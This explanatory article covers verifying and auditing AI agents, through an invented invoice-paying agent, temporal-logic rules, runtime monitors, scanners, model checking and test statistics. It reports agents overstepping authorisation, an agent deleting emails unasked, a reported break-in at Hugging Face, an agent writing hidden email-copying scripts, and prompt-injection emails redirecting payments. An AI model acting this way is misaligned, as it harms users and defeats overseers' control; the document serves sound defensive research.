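# Verifying and auditing AI agents: what the tools check, what they miss, and how logs support accountability

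## What an AI agent does and what it means to verify or audit one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses what to do next until a task ends. The model only turns text into more text. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like search a mailbox, edit a file or order a bank transfer. Verifying an agent means checking whether it keeps a stated rule. Auditing one means working out from trustworthy records what it did, whether it kept the rules and who answers for the outcome. Software engineers and accountants did both long before agents existed, but they could usually look up what was supposed to happen next in the program or the procedure, whereas an agent's model chooses this at each step.

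Agents already overstep what their users allow. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks designed to pressure them into exceeding their instructions. The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use because the tasks were designed to produce this behaviour. According to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), all major US banks use agents, for payments among other things, and several have tightened the limits on them since OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

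### The agent loop

In this invented example, a small firm runs an agent that reads its accounts inbox and pays supplier invoices. The bookkeeper has given it four tools (`read_inbox`, `look_up_supplier`, `request_approval` and `send_payment`) and two rules. She must approve any payment above €1,000 before it goes out, and the agent may send money only to bank accounts in the firm's supplier file. One run goes like this.

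1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains the firm's standing instructions, a list of the tools with the arguments each one takes, and the bookkeeper's request to pay today's invoices.
2. The model produces its output. This is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. Here it is a call to `read_inbox`.
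3. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the end of the prompt: an email from a paper supplier, with an invoice for €1,840.
4. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which now calls `look_up_supplier` and, on the next pass, `request_approval`. The bookkeeper presses "yes" and the harness adds her answer.
5. The model calls `send_payment` with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness passes the order to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation.
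6. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The model produces only the outputs. Everything else in the list is conventional code, a person, or somebody else's server. The model writes a request and the harness acts on it, so the model never contacts the bank directly. Before the harness acts, another program can inspect the request and refuse it.

Working products follow the same pattern, including Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A tool call reaches the Codex harness as a small structured item containing the function's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result carries the same identifier, so anyone reading the items later can match each result to its request. A single user instruction can trigger hundreds of these calls.

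The harness is the natural place to keep a record, since all of this passes through it. A trace is the ordered sequence of events in one run. A log is the stored record of a trace, and it may be incomplete or inaccurate. A transcript is a log that also includes the model's text.

Bolin's account of Codex makes it fairly easy to see where the record is incomplete. Codex gets the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, again partly encrypted, and the model continues from that list. A log that stored only the current prompt would then lose the earlier steps. Logging each event as it happened would preserve them, but some of what the model worked from afterwards would still be unreadable. Codex also confines only its own command-line tool. Tools on other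 companies' servers have to enforce their own limits, and the harness has only what it sent them and what they returned. For the invented agent, the bank's statement supplies some of the missing information.

### Verification, monitoring, auditing and accountability

Before a program can verify that an agent kept a rule, someone has to turn the rule into a specification, a statement about traces precise enough for a program to decide. The bookkeeper's first rule becomes "before every `send_payment` above €1,000, the trace contains a 'yes' from `request_approval` for the same invoice". A check against the log then returns "kept", "broken" or "undecidable from the log". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the third result. If the log records a payment but not its amount, no other entries can settle whether the payment needed approval.

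In computer science, "verification" often means something stronger, a proof that covers every possible run. Nobody can provide one for the model inside an agent. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, notes that proving properties of neural networks is NP-hard (nobody has an efficient general method for such problems) and that today's language models are too large to verify exhaustively. Two narrower options remain. One can prove things about the harness. For example, if its code cannot reach the bank without a recorded approval, no model output will change that, provided the agent has no other route to the bank. One can also check the runs that took place, which computer scientists call runtime verification. This gives firm answers about the run being examined but, as Koohestani concedes, proves nothing about paths the agent did not take.

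A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports breaches of a specification. A gate is a monitor that acts before a tool call runs and can allow the call, block it or send it to a person.

Auditing usually starts from a complaint. Suppose that three weeks after the invented payment the supplier writes to say that no money has arrived. Somebody now has to establish which account the money went to, where the agent got the account number, and whether the bookkeeper's approval covered it. Nian and colleagues separate three things that are easy to run together here:

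- **Accountability** is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with the rules and can assign responsibility for a violation.
- **Auditability** is a property of the system, which produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
- **Auditing** is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

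The firm fixed how auditable its agent is long before the supplier complained, when it chose what the harness would store.

Nian and colleagues' main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by their definitions, since they take accountability to mean that an auditor can reach a verdict from the record alone. Their more substantive claims are that a record must meet five separate conditions to support such a verdict, and that present systems mostly fall short. Their evidence for the shortfall is indirect. They scanned six open-source projects with their own tool and counted security flaws as a proxy for gaps in the evidence. They acknowledge both limits, and that they have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system.

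An audit also differs from a test of whether the agent did its job. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails on its own. A test of task completion would pass this run, and so would a test for harm, because she lost nothing important. But she asked only for suggestions, so the agent did not have permission to archive or delete anything, even though it was able to.

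Nian and colleagues think better models will not make auditing unnecessary, and they seem right. Training can make breaches rarer, but it leaves no evidence about what a particular system did on a particular day. Even a perfectly aligned model, one whose aims are exactly those its makers intended, cannot be audited if the software around it keeps poor records. A gate that can block payments also needs records, both to explain the payments it stops and to trace the ones it lets through. Ordinary dashboards are of limited help because they can show prompts and tool names but omit who approved a call or on whose behalf the agent made it.

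### Before, during and after a run

When a check takes place heavily affects what it can find. Nian and colleagues sort the available tools into those that detect problems before deployment, enforce rules during a run, or recover the facts afterwards. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditing methods, make the same division according to the evidence available: a declared configuration, the part of a trace recorded so far, or a finished trace.

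Before deployment, an inspector can examine an agent's code, configuration and permissions. An inspector of the invented agent could discover that `send_payment` accepts any account number, that nothing in the harness forces a request for approval, or that the log drops the arguments of each call. Zhao and colleagues ask at this stage whether the agent has capabilities that its task does not need. The inspector cannot discover how the agent will behave. The firm can run it on trial invoices first, but the traces will only record what it did in those trials. Koohestani warns that even a proof that holds before deployment may fail once the agent interacts with the real world, because conditions there change and agents adapt to them.

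The run is the only time when anyone can still stop a payment. According to Nian and colleagues, it is also the only time when a system can both observe a live action and create protected evidence of it. But the checker has only the steps so far. Suppose the invented agent splits the €1,840 invoice into two payments of €920. The first looks like any other small payment, and the split becomes visible only at the second, after half the money has gone.

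Koohestani's AgentGuard calculates how likely an agent is to succeed, using a probabilistic model built from counts of how often the agent has moved from one state to another. This forecast is useful for deciding when to step in, but it is based on past behaviour and does not check the present run. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and developers still have to define the states by hand.

A monitor also covers only the system it runs in. It can usually record which component made a call, but it records the chain of requests that led to the call less reliably.

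After the agent has acted, the auditor may have the whole trace, the outcome, and the records of other parties such as the bank and the supplier. This is more evidence than is available at any other stage, but the payment has already gone through. The auditor cannot recover information that nobody recorded and that left no evidence elsewhere. A digital signature that the firm adds to the log at this stage cannot show whether anyone altered the log before it was signed.

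Even a complete trace takes a lot of interpreting. Zhao and colleagues gave auditing methods the traces of 126 failed runs in which people had marked the step at fault. The best method ranked that step first in 45% of the runs, compared with 12% for random choice. They point out that such a score is hard to explain because it could result from either a trace that records too little or a weak method.

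### What a trace leaves open about the model's aims

Suppose the auditor finds that the agent in the invented example paid the €1,840 into an account whose number came from the email and is not in the supplier file. The log proves that the agent broke the second rule, but the same sequence of tool calls fits several explanations. A forged email may have misled the model, it may have confused two suppliers, or training may have made it too prone to finish tasks. Conceivably, it was pursuing a goal of its own. The firm can establish the breach and remedy the loss without knowing why it happened, but the fix that would prevent another breach depends on the cause.

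Developers with far more access than a small firm can also struggle to establish why an agent acted as it did. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, after a reset of its context, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed the event on 18 November 2026, could establish what the agent had done but described itself as "uncertain" about the cause. It suspected a side effect of training against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read).

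A transcript that includes the model's written reasoning gives the auditor more information. But that reasoning is also output from the same model, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the tool call.

Agents can overstep with no attacker involved, so a breach alone does not establish a hostile cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% under malicious injections.

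A clean log also doesn't show that an agent has good aims. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, and even the most restrained acted outside its authorisation in 10.5% of runs. If every run carried that risk independently, such an agent would complete ten runs in a row without a breach about one time in three.

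## Stating the rules an agent must keep, and which can be checked

No program can check the instruction "never pay the wrong party" until someone defines which events count as paying and what makes a party wrong. For the invented invoice agent, paying is any call to `send_payment`, but "wrong" is harder to define. The bookkeeper could mean an account missing from the supplier file, an account belonging to another supplier, or a supplier the firm owes nothing. She chose the first meaning because the harness can look up an account number in the supplier file.

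Her specification therefore covers less than she wants. If the agent pays the paper supplier's invoice into the window cleaner's account, it pays the wrong party but still keeps the rule, since both accounts are in the file. She could require each payment to go to the account the file lists for the supplier named on the invoice. The log would then have to record which invoice each payment settles, and the rule would still allow payment for paper that never arrived. Each further improvement needs another recorded fact, and eventually the firm will not have the record it needs.

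### A rule written as a formula

Many of the rules people want agents to keep are about order. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. This is their rule that every destructive action, such as a deletion, needs an earlier approval:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

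From left to right, the symbols mean:

- **□**: at every step of the trace.
- **∀a**: for every a, where a is a label that links an action to its approval, such as the name of a file.
- **destructive(a)**: the agent takes a destructive action on a at this step.
- **→**: if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. A step with no destructive action satisfies the rule automatically.
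- **◆**: at this step or some earlier one. This operator makes the formula "past-time", because it only looks backwards.
- **approved(a)**: someone approves the action on a.

A monitor searches for the opposite pattern, destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It keeps a list and adds an action's label whenever someone approves that action. When the agent attempts a destructive action, the monitor reports a breach if the label is not on the list. The monitor doesn't need to wait for later events, so it can reach a verdict before the action runs. The bookkeeper's approval rule has the same form, with payments above €1,000 in place of destructive actions and the invoice number as the label.

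The formula is exact, but the verdict also depends on choices that people make outside it, such as which tools count as destructive. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes by looking for words such as "delete" and "purge" in their names. The results exactly matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched unrelated tools with "Slack", the messaging service, in their names.

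What the rule permits also depends on what the label a covers. In one set of recorded attacks, a applied to the whole run, so a single approval covered every later risky action. ◆ also allows the same approval to count more than once. If the bookkeeper approves an invoice once and the agent pays it twice, both payments satisfy the rule. To forbid the second payment, the rule would have to require an approval given after the previous payment of the same invoice.

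### Four classes of rule

Kekatos and colleagues sort rules into four classes according to the information a checker needs. The simplest rules apply only to the current call, such as "no single payment may exceed €5,000". To check them, the checker needs the tool's name and arguments but no record of earlier calls. Many existing guardrails work this way, so they miss harm that builds up over several calls, such as when an agent splits an invoice into two payments that are each under the limit.

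Other rules relate the call to earlier data, for example "the account number must come from the supplier file". Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs from a banking benchmark in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the normal run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the lookup returns that supplier's account as one the user has dealt with before. In the attacked run, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the account number appears only in that email. A checker that sees only the final call cannot tell the two runs apart. It needs the payee's account number, the results of earlier lookups and the source of each value. The source matters because an attacker can format an email to look like an account record. A safer version of the rule accepts a number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent itself made.

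A rule can include a time limit, such as "an approval is valid for 24 hours". In the formula, ◆ becomes ◆[0, 24 h], meaning "at some point in the last 24 hours". The checker then needs reliable clock times as well as the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule of this form on data exports. Their monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one 48 hours after it, and accepted another once consent had been renewed. They wrote these logs themselves because none of the three benchmarks they audited records real times, so the test shows that the language can express such rules but not how often agents break them. The monitor also needs its own clock to detect missed deadlines. If the agent must answer each supplier within two days and does nothing, no tool call arrives to trigger the check.

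The last class of rules concerns the meaning of text. An example is "do not promise a supplier a payment date that the bookkeeper has not agreed". The log may hold every word of the email, but a person or another model still has to decide whether "you should see it by Friday" is a promise, and needs a criterion for deciding. Kekatos and colleagues place such rules outside what their monitor can check, along with privacy leaks and unsafe advice. In *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims to old ones with no stated criterion for a correct match.

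A monitor can still use such a judgement. If a second model marks each outgoing email as "promise" or "no promise", the monitor can require an approval before every email marked "promise". It applies that rule exactly, but the whole check is only as reliable as the marks. Better records can sometimes remove the need for judgement. To check the rule "Pay only for goods we ordered", someone has to read the invoice, but if the firm issues purchase order numbers, a program can compare those instead.

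### What a finite trace can refute

Temporal logic can also look forwards. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, give the example of two processes that share a resource. One requirement is that the system never grants the resource to both at once. Another is that every request eventually leads to a grant:

G ¬( g₀ ∧ g₁ ) and G ( r₀ → F g₀ )

Here G means the same as □, F means "now or at some later step", r₀ is a request by process 0, and g₀ and g₁ are grants to the two processes.

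The "never" formula is a safety property. Every breach happens at a definite step and cannot be undone later, so a finite trace is enough to show that the system broke the rule. The "eventually" formula is a liveness property. The logic defines its formulas over infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one, which could always continue in a way that satisfies "eventually". In the invented example, three weeks of silence do not show that the agent will never answer a supplier.

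Safety properties have the opposite limitation. A trace can show that an agent broke a "never" rule, but not that the agent will keep it in the future, since the agent may keep the rule for a thousand payments and break it on the next.

Some rules combine safety and liveness. "Hold the payment until the bookkeeper answers" contains a safety part (no payment before the answer) and, in the usual definition of "until", a liveness part (the answer eventually arrives). An auditor can use the log to prove that the agent paid too early, but not that the bookkeeper will never reply.

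Most agent runs end, which makes rules that use "eventually" easier to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence and uses a version of the logic made for finite traces. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends", so a checker can decide whether the agent kept the rule once the harness has recorded the end. For an agent that watches an inbox indefinitely, the firm can write "within two days" instead of "eventually". The rule is then a safety property, so a finite trace can show that the agent broke it.

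### Rules that a single trace cannot settle

Suppose the firm does not want its suppliers to learn how much cash it holds. The agent can see the bank balance, and it emails a supplier that payment will go out on the 30th, without mentioning the balance. If the agent would have offered the 5th with more money in the bank, the supplier can infer something about the balance from the date. Checking for this requires comparing the run with another in which only the balance differs, and the log of a single run, however detailed, does not contain that comparison. Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties, because they concern sets of traces rather than individual traces.

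Two runs would not be enough either, because a model's output can vary by chance and the agent may offer different dates for the same balance. A tester would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each date came up. A clear difference would reveal a leak, but even without one, there could still be a small leak or one that appears only with a different email. Claims about how often an agent breaks a rule also need many runs, because a few runs without a violation are weak evidence.

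The firm could enforce a cruder rule on each trace separately, such as "send no email to a supplier after reading the balance". This rule would block many harmless emails, but a monitor can check it exactly.

Rules about intent are even harder to check. "Never try to deceive a supplier" forbids lies but not mistakes, and both can leave the same trace. The monitors that Kekatos and colleagues use read messages, tool calls and results, but not the model's internal reasoning. A second model could read any written reasoning in the log, but that text may not reflect how the first model actually reasoned. Comparing runs provides some evidence of intent, though far from a definite verdict on whether the agent kept the rule. If the agent makes false statements only when the supplier cannot check them, they are less likely to be simple mistakes.

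### Who writes the specification

Few bookkeepers can write temporal logic, so developers would like language models to translate the rules into it. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the field's bottleneck. In May 2026 they searched six databases for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. A single reviewer screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. Fifteen are mainly about verification, ten about enforcement and eight about specification, with one counted under both enforcement and specification. The other six are background works. Thirteen studies use temporal logic as their formal basis, nine rely on heuristics, such as asking a model to criticise a plan, and only one uses a probabilistic method. Fifteen studies check plans before execution, eight during it and six afterwards, while the other nine have no definite moment of checking.

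These counts describe the field only approximately. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September, they agreed well on what to include, but they found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed, including Koohestani's AgentGuard. They also judged three of the survey's studies out of scope because those studies are about translating English into temporal logic in general and involve no agent.

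The survey reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a formal planning language have the right meaning. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested several models. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. Both models date from 2024. The task was to turn descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, a language for specifying the starting state and the goal to a planning program. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and none of them contains a safety rule. Many of the errors arose because the models added object types that the puzzle's definition did not use. Such formal errors are weak evidence that a model would misunderstand "ask before you pay". Dantas and colleagues give the survey's figure their lowest certainty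 rating, which means that they expect further studies to produce substantially different numbers.

More importantly for agents, Zuo and colleagues found that a planning program could solve 94.4% of the puzzles GPT-4o wrote, although most of them were the wrong puzzles. A translation can therefore run without errors and still be wrong. Similarly, a monitor could load a badly translated rule for an agent without an error and never report a breach.

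For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues give a range of 44.4% to 86.11%, also from one small study. Cosler and colleagues collected 36 sentences that five experts expected to be difficult for a model to translate. Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model (not the later programming agent of the same name), translated 16 of them correctly. After the researchers corrected the translations of individual phrases, in at most three rounds per sentence, the total rose to 31.

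Some of the initial failures were plain errors, such as translating "Whenever a holds, b holds as well" as "a and b both hold at every step". Others came from ambiguous English. One expert wrote that b must hold "in the next two steps", meaning the current step or the one after it, but the model translated this as exactly two steps later. The improvement to 31 shows that phrase-by-phrase correction can work. But the researchers knew the logic and could compare their results with the experts' formulas, and a bookkeeper would have neither advantage.

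*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models can translate policies into the rule language of Agent-C, the paper's system for enforcing rules about the order of actions. That may well be true, but the paper's own example rules show that even specialists can easily produce translations that differ from the policy. One shop policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The printed rule is looser, because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name and does not check that the customer has such a card. Another policy lets the agent identify customers by email address or by name and postcode, but the printed rule is stricter and accepts only the email lookup. Other parts of the system may make up for these differences, but a reader who trusted the formulas to match the policies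 would be misled about what the formulas enforce.

None of these studies measures how often a current model correctly translates the kind of rule the bookkeeper needs. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% is not an estimate of that rate, and it does not refute Kamath and colleagues. It is sensible to treat a model's translation as a draft and test it on short traces for which the right verdict is obvious. For the approval rule, these could include a payment with an approval before it, one with an approval only afterwards, one with no approval, and two payments after a single approval. The bookkeeper can give the right verdict in each case without reading the formula. These tests will catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

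The table below sorts rules for the invented agent by the strongest check available. "Exactly" holds only if the log is complete and accurate and the specification matches what the bookkeeper meant.

| Rule | Strongest check | What the check needs, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds €5,000 | Exactly | The arguments of the call |
| Every payment above €1,000 has an earlier approval for the same invoice | Exactly | Approvals and payments labelled with the invoice number |
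| The account number came from the supplier file | Exactly | Earlier lookups, with the source of each value |
| The approval is less than 24 hours old | Exactly | Reliable clock times |
| The agent pays or refuses every invoice before the run ends | Exactly, after the run | A record of each invoice and of the end of the run |
| The agent breaks a given rule in fewer than 1% of runs | Statistically | Many runs that resemble future use |
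| Emails to suppliers do not depend on the bank balance | Statistically | Many repeated runs that differ only in the balance |
| No email promises a date that the bookkeeper has not agreed | Judged only by another model, or by a person | A clear criterion and a known error rate for the judge |
| The agent eventually answers every supplier, with no deadline and no end to the run | Not checkable from a log | Any finite trace could still continue with an answer |
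| The model will never request a payment to an unlisted account, whatever it reads | Not checkable with present tools | No method covers every possible input to a large model |
| The agent never tries to deceive a supplier | Not checkable with present tools | The same trace can result from a mistake or from deception |

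## Checking an agent before it is deployed

Before the hypothetical firm connects its agent to the bank, it can check the code around the model, the order of steps that code allows, the function that enforces a particular rule, and the whole agent's behaviour in trial runs. The first three checks cover ordinary software, so only the trial runs test the model itself.

### Scanning the code and configuration

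A static scanner checks an agent's source code and configuration files for known dangerous patterns without running the code. Its main technique is taint tracking, in which it marks data from outside as "tainted", follows that data through the code, and reports any path by which the data reaches a potentially damaging operation.

Suppose that `look_up_supplier` builds a database query in SQL by pasting in the supplier's name, which the model copies from an email. An attacker could email an invoice with SQL commands in the supplier's name, and the database might run them. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for flaws like this in four steps.

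1. It marks the sources of tainted data, such as function parameters, model output and incoming web requests.
2. It builds a graph of how data moves through the function.
3. It looks for code that makes the data safe, such as a query that keeps the name separate from the SQL.
4. It searches the graph for a path from a source to a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command.

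Scanners for web applications typically follow data from a web request to a query or command. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that agents need a different scheme, because an email, for example, reaches a tool through the model, and no line of code connects the two. Agent Audit therefore treats the arguments of every tool as tainted. It also reads the configuration files that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and flags problems such as overly broad file access or missing authentication.

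Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested the scanner on 22 samples they had assembled, which contained 42 known flaws. The scanner found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten and raised no false alarms. Ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP configurations, which Semgrep does not analyse, so their inclusion explains part of the gap.

A clean report can also omit a real flaw. Agent Audit gives a flaw inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, multiplies this by 0.20 if it finds a safety check, and suppresses findings below 0.30. It accepts Python's `isinstance` as a safety check, but `isinstance` tests only a value's type, so a supplier's name containing SQL would still pass as text. By the published numbers, this check would lower the confidence to 0.18, and Agent Audit would suppress the finding unless another adjustment raised the score.

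Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects with the same tool, which produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% fell under "tool misuse", meaning that a tool accepts input from the model without validating it. The findings concern security rather than auditability, so a project could fix all of its findings and still keep no record of who approved a payment. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so the total is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of the projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, are programming agents designed to run commands that a model writes. The danger of this depends largely on how well the harness isolates the commands.

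A pass means only that the scanner found no match for its rules in the code it could analyse. Agent Audit follows data within one function at a time, so it would lose track of the supplier's name if `look_up_supplier` passed it to a helper function that ran the query. It analyses Python in depth, but searches JavaScript and TypeScript only for text patterns. It also doesn't check code against the firm's own rules. A `send_payment` that accepts any account number may contain no coding error, and bank transfers are not among the dangerous operations the paper lists. Some relevant facts, such as the limits the bank has set on the firm's login, are not in the source code.

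The analysis can also raise a false alarm by flagging a tainted path that no email could make the agent take. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that tests for this. After the tool finds a tainted path in an MCP server's code, it searches for a prompt that makes a real agent trigger the flaw.

### Checking every path through a fixed workflow

A scanner looks for bad patterns, but the bookkeeper wants to know whether the agent can ever pay a large invoice without her approval. A model checker can answer this if the harness fixes the order of steps. The "model" is a finite description of the system, not a language model. The checker takes that description and a rule in temporal logic, explores every state the system can reach, and either confirms that no run breaks the rule or produces a run that does.

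Suppose the harness handles invoices above €1,000 one at a time, with these steps:

| State | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | Waiting |
| Waiting for the bookkeeper | Approved, if she answers "yes"; Reading the next invoice, if she answers "no" |
| Approved | Paid |
| Paid | Reading the next invoice |

The workflow can enter Paid only from Approved, and it can enter Approved only when the bookkeeper says yes. Every path from Reading to Paid therefore includes her approval of that invoice. The workflow can run forever in infinitely many ways, but it has only four states and five transitions, so the checker finishes quickly. If a developer later adds a transition from Waiting to Paid so that invoices don't get stuck while the bookkeeper is on holiday, the checker returns the run Reading, Waiting, Paid, which skips her approval.

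If the language model chooses the next step instead, it can read another invoice, ask for approval or pay from any state, though only the bookkeeper can move an invoice to Approved. The checker immediately finds a run that goes straight from Reading to Paid, which breaks the approval rule. The developer can restore the rule by making the harness refuse `send_payment` in every state except Approved and cancel the approval when the agent turns to another invoice. The proof then depends on this refusal, called a gate, rather than on the model's choices.

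When the model chooses its own steps, the harness cannot restore every guarantee of the fixed workflow. In the fixed workflow, an approved invoice always gets paid as long as the harness keeps running, because the Approved state has only one exit. A model that chooses its own steps can leave an approved invoice unpaid, read the next one, and repeat this forever. The harness can forbid steps but cannot make the model choose a particular one. It could pay the invoice itself, but that would bring back part of the fixed workflow.

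Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a more general result of this kind. In his example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own accounts. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A central component sees the whole state and accepts a proposal only if every declared rule remains true. He proves that the rules then hold even if an attacker controls the agents' proposals. The guarantee excludes badly specified rules, and a human in charge can still approve changes that break the rules. He also recommends separate monitoring, because real software has bugs that his theorems do not cover.

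Model checking has the same gap, because its result applies to the description, and the deployed code may differ from it. The description also has to be small. If the firm processes 20 invoices at once and each can be in any of four states, there are 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Developers leave out detail to keep the description small, but if they leave out amounts, they cannot check a rule about payments above €1,000.

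*AgentVerify* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, assumes the language model may choose anything and reduces its benchmark agent to about 120 states. It reports 86.67% accuracy on 15 scenarios and 80% for a rival method, a difference of one scenario. The test used recorded traces, so it does not measure how well the method checks a workflow before it runs.

### Proving that a policy function keeps its contract

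A gate needs code that decides which calls to allow, and that code may be wrong. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write this code and then tries to prove it correct before the agent runs. The model takes a security request in English and a description of the agent, and writes a policy function in Python and a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. A validation step lists ambiguities for the user to resolve, or chooses the most plausible readings if no user is available. The system then generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them or the system reaches a fixed number of attempts.

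The last step is the proof. For the bookkeeper's approval rule, the function might be:

```python
def allow(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 1000 or approved
```

The contract takes the form of a Hoare triple, written {P} code {Q}. It means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards:

{ amount ≥ 0 } allow { (result ∧ amount > 1000) → approved }

The program verifier Nagini treats `amount` and `approved` as unknowns and checks two cases that together cover every possible amount. If the amount is €1,000 or less, the contract requires nothing. If it is more, the function returns the value of `approved`, so it allows only approved payments. If the model had written 10000 in the function by mistake, the verifier could have returned a counterexample, such as an unapproved payment of €5,000, and the model would have tried again.

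A successful proof shows that the function meets its contract for every input that satisfies P, but the contract itself may be wrong. If the model writes €10,000 instead of €1,000 in both the function and the contract, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a user must check the contract by hand, so the specification errors that affect any translated rule can occur here too.

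The function's inputs are a less obvious weakness, because VeriGuard uses a language model to fill them in from the agent's text. If an email contains the words "your bookkeeper has already approved this", the model might set `approved` to true. The function would then allow the payment, as its contract permits. The firm can avoid this by taking both inputs from the harness, which holds the payment order and the bookkeeper's actual answer.

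The benchmark results do not show how much the proof contributes. VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on Agent Security Bench, but so did a language model that judged each action directly, without a proof. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, 63.3% compared with 40.2% when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate of attacks reached zero before they added the proof step. On a second benchmark, which covers user permissions on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4o decided 95.1% of cases correctly. Where the proof succeeded, any remaining errors must have come from the contract, the arguments or the surrounding system.

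### Why nobody can prove the same of the model

It would be better to prove that the model never requests a payment to an unlisted account, whatever it reads. Trying every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of just 1,000 tokens.

A verifier could instead reason about whole groups of inputs at once, as Nagini does, but a neural network produces too many cases. One common type of artificial neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, which is how researchers have proved some properties of small networks, but large language models have far more neurons and more complicated parts. Another method avoids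 the separate cases by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they no longer exclude any output. Koohestani lists both approaches among those that scale poorly.

The strict version of the claim is usually false, because in ordinary sampling a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. A call to `send_payment` with any given account number therefore has some probability, however small. A proof would have to show that this probability stays below some limit for every input, or rely on software that blocks the call.

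### Testing what the agent does

The firm can instead run the agent on trial invoices with a simulated bank and count the breaches. If there are none, the strength of that evidence depends on how many runs there were and how closely they resemble real use.

Automated auditing tools produce such trials in large numbers. With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a "seed" instruction in plain English. For the invented agent, it might be "play a supplier who has changed banks and urgently needs payment today". An auditor model then builds the scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript, by default on 36 dimensions such as deceiving the user. Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models and warns that the scores are generally informative for comparing models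 but rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. A firm that wants a failure rate for its own agent needs scenarios that resemble the agent's work.

Suppose the invented agent completes 300 such runs without a breach. If its true breach rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

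(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's breach rate is about 1%. An agent with a breach rate of 1% would still complete 300 clean runs about one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the firm pays 200 invoices a month, a breach rate of 1% would mean two bad payments a month on average.

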